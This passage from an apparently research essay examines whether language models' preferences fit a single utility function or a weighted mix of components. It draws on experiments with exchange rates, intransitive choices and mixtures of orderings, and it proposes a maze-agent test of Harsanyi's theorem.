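| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly produce better or worse work on request, and a harmful outcome made their work worse, so they weren't simply ignoring the stakes. But their own rankings of outcomes had no reliable effect on the quality of their work. A utility function fitted to a model's answers may therefore describe how it answers questions about preferences, and not aims that govern its other behaviour. If so, Harsanyi's premise about the whole agent holds, at best, for a narrow part of what the model does.

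All these experiments measure the network as a whole, and even a utility function that predicted every answer would not identify the network's components. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later closely follow a hyperbolic discount curve, which could come from one component or from several.

### Trade-offs that change with the task

Some experiments provide more direct evidence about the weights by measuring how much of one good a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve to a model's utility for different quantities of each good. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

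Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether exchange rates of this kind stay the same when a model's task changes. They gave five models the same choices, both as bare questions and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. Changing the task had a much larger effect than rewording the question.

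If each kind of good has its own component, and the component's utility doesn't depend on what the model is writing, then fixed weights require the exchange rates between goods to be the same in every task. A shift from one to one in an essay to about two and a half to one in a news article would mean that the weights had changed, just as the two shards' bidding powers change between the room with the doughnut and the room with the mirror.

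Alternatively, a model that writes a video script in the first person may be predicting what its user would say. Each task would then call up a different character with its own fixed trade-offs, and there would be no single whole whose weights could vary. Similar doubts apply to *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), which asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between the prices of two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but the answers departed from this so much that no single utility function could summarise them. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so their answers might be inconsistent even if their own preferences were not.

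Greater capability doesn't seem to remove the effect of the task. Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare countries on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture. They tested each question across ten pairs of tasks, making 60 comparisons per model. The answers shifted significantly in 15 of these for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed weights would therefore not necessarily emerge as models improve.

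### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) try to infer a model's components from its inconsistent choices. They gave seven models every pair from lists of 50 items and asked, for example, which joke was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent. If its choices came from one utility function plus random noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every item, it would choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule far too often for chance to explain, even when the question's wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

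The language model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that such cycles arise from a mixture of several consistent orderings. In their statistical model, each answer follows one ordering picked at random, apart from some noise. This statistical model often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did, especially in dilemmas about a car.

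If this account of a language model is right, the model has components but does not satisfy Harsanyi's premise about the whole. Suppose three components, each equally likely to determine an answer, have these utilities.

| Option | First component | Second component | Third component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the three components prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a random component makes each decision, the model's usual choices therefore form a cycle. A model that added the components' utilities would be indifferent between the three options, and no choice of weights could give it a cycle. Letting a random component decide resembles the linear pool of Lee and colleagues, while Harsanyi's formula corresponds to their logarithmic pool.

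The inferred orderings may not be values, though. When Chawla and colleagues asked the models which of two cities has more people, four of the seven again seemed to have several orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in the most common one. The model is persistently confused about Denver, and similar confusion could lead the method to find components in moral dilemmas. In the car dilemmas, this model appeared to use nearly five orderings, but the method allowed at most five and became less reliable at that number in trials on artificial data. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has confirmed the components by other means and that correlated noise could produce similar patterns.

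*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It tested five models on twelve sets of moral choices each. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, though no model had one in all twelve. The hypothesis that each choice comes from one of several rankings fitted fewer sets, and no model satisfied it in most of its sets. This is compatible with the result from Chawla and colleagues, who compared how well the descriptions predict choices, whereas this test checked whether the choice frequencies satisfy each description's requirements. A mixture of rankings may approximate a model's choices better in some tasks without being how the model works.

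### A test with independently identified components

None of these experiments tests the prediction that makes Harsanyi's theorem interesting, which is that fixed weights on known components determine what the whole agent prefers. To test it, a researcher would have to identify the components without using the choices they are supposed to explain, fit the weights in one set of situations, and predict choices in another.

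Suppose a network has learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the upper right corner. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* suggests that such an agent might have one shard for approaching cheese and another for moving to the corner. A researcher could look for activity that tracks each target, suppress the corner activity, and observe how the agent chooses between passages that lead to different places with known probabilities. Repeating this with the cheese activity suppressed instead would give a ranking of lotteries for each candidate component. If either ranking violated the axioms, or existed only when the cheese was in view, the theorem wouldn't apply. Suppressing one component may also change how the other works, so the researcher would need to check that different ways of suppressing it give the same ranking.

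The next step is to hold these utility functions fixed and fit only the weights. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) first fits a function to a model's ratings of how outcomes feel, then holds that function fixed and fits weights to predict the model's choices between gambles. Because the function can't adjust to the gambles, it is less likely to fit them by accident. Its weights apply to gains, losses and sure options, but the procedure would work equally well for weights on components.

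Suppose the fit gives cheese a weight of 2 and the corner a weight of 1, with each component's utility running from 0 to 1. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 20 percentage points of its chance of reaching the corner to gain 10 points on its chance of getting the cheese. The researcher would check whether this limit holds in mazes of other sizes and layouts. They would also offer the agent two passages between which both components are indifferent. One leads with equal probability to both the cheese and the corner or to neither, and the other leads with equal probability to only the cheese or only the corner. The main hypotheses make different predictions about this choice.

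| How the components combine | As the loss to the corner grows | Two equally good passages | In new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Agent refuses beyond 20 points | No preference | Same limit |
| Sum with a bonus for reaching both | Limit depends on how often both succeed | Prefers "both or neither" | Same pattern |
| Weights that depend on the situation | Agent refuses beyond some limit | No preference | Different limit |
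| A random component decides | Agent accepts equally often at any loss | No preference | Same frequency |

The second row describes a robot like the one whose customers tip only for perfect deliveries. The size of the residual would measure how far the agent departs from a weighted sum. The fourth row applies Chawla and colleagues' proposal to this case. If the cheese component alone determines the choice, the agent accepts any gain in cheese, however much the corner component loses, so a larger loss to the corner component wouldn't make the agent refuse more often.

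The researcher has to decide in advance how freely the weights may vary, because almost any behaviour would fit if every maze could have its own weights. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* likewise counts a shard model as refuted if no consistent function from situations to bidding power predicts the agent's behaviour, or if the function merely lists every situation with the move the agent made. Weights that follow a simple rule would still allow testable predictions. In the example with the two shards, the eating shard has ten times the other's power when a doughnut is in the room and five times when one is next door. With doughnuts in both places, the ratio would be 15 to 2 if each shard's powers add up and 50 to 1 if they multiply, which an experiment could test.

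Parts of such a test already exist for language models. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a psychological model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs competing utility functions. They fit the weights to text written by language models and found large shifts in these values early in post-training. The utility functions come from a theory of human speakers, so they don't depend on the data being fitted, but a good fit wouldn't show that the network contains them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences inferred from strategic games with those that models reveal in separate choice tasks, the kind of check across situations that the last step requires.

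Finding the components is still the hardest part. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for their inferred orderings in a model's written reasoning or its internal activity. A researcher who found activity that distinguished two of these orderings could suppress the activity linked to one and see whether the other then predicted the model's answers. If suppressing it made no difference, the orderings and any weights on them would be a convenient summary of the model's answers.
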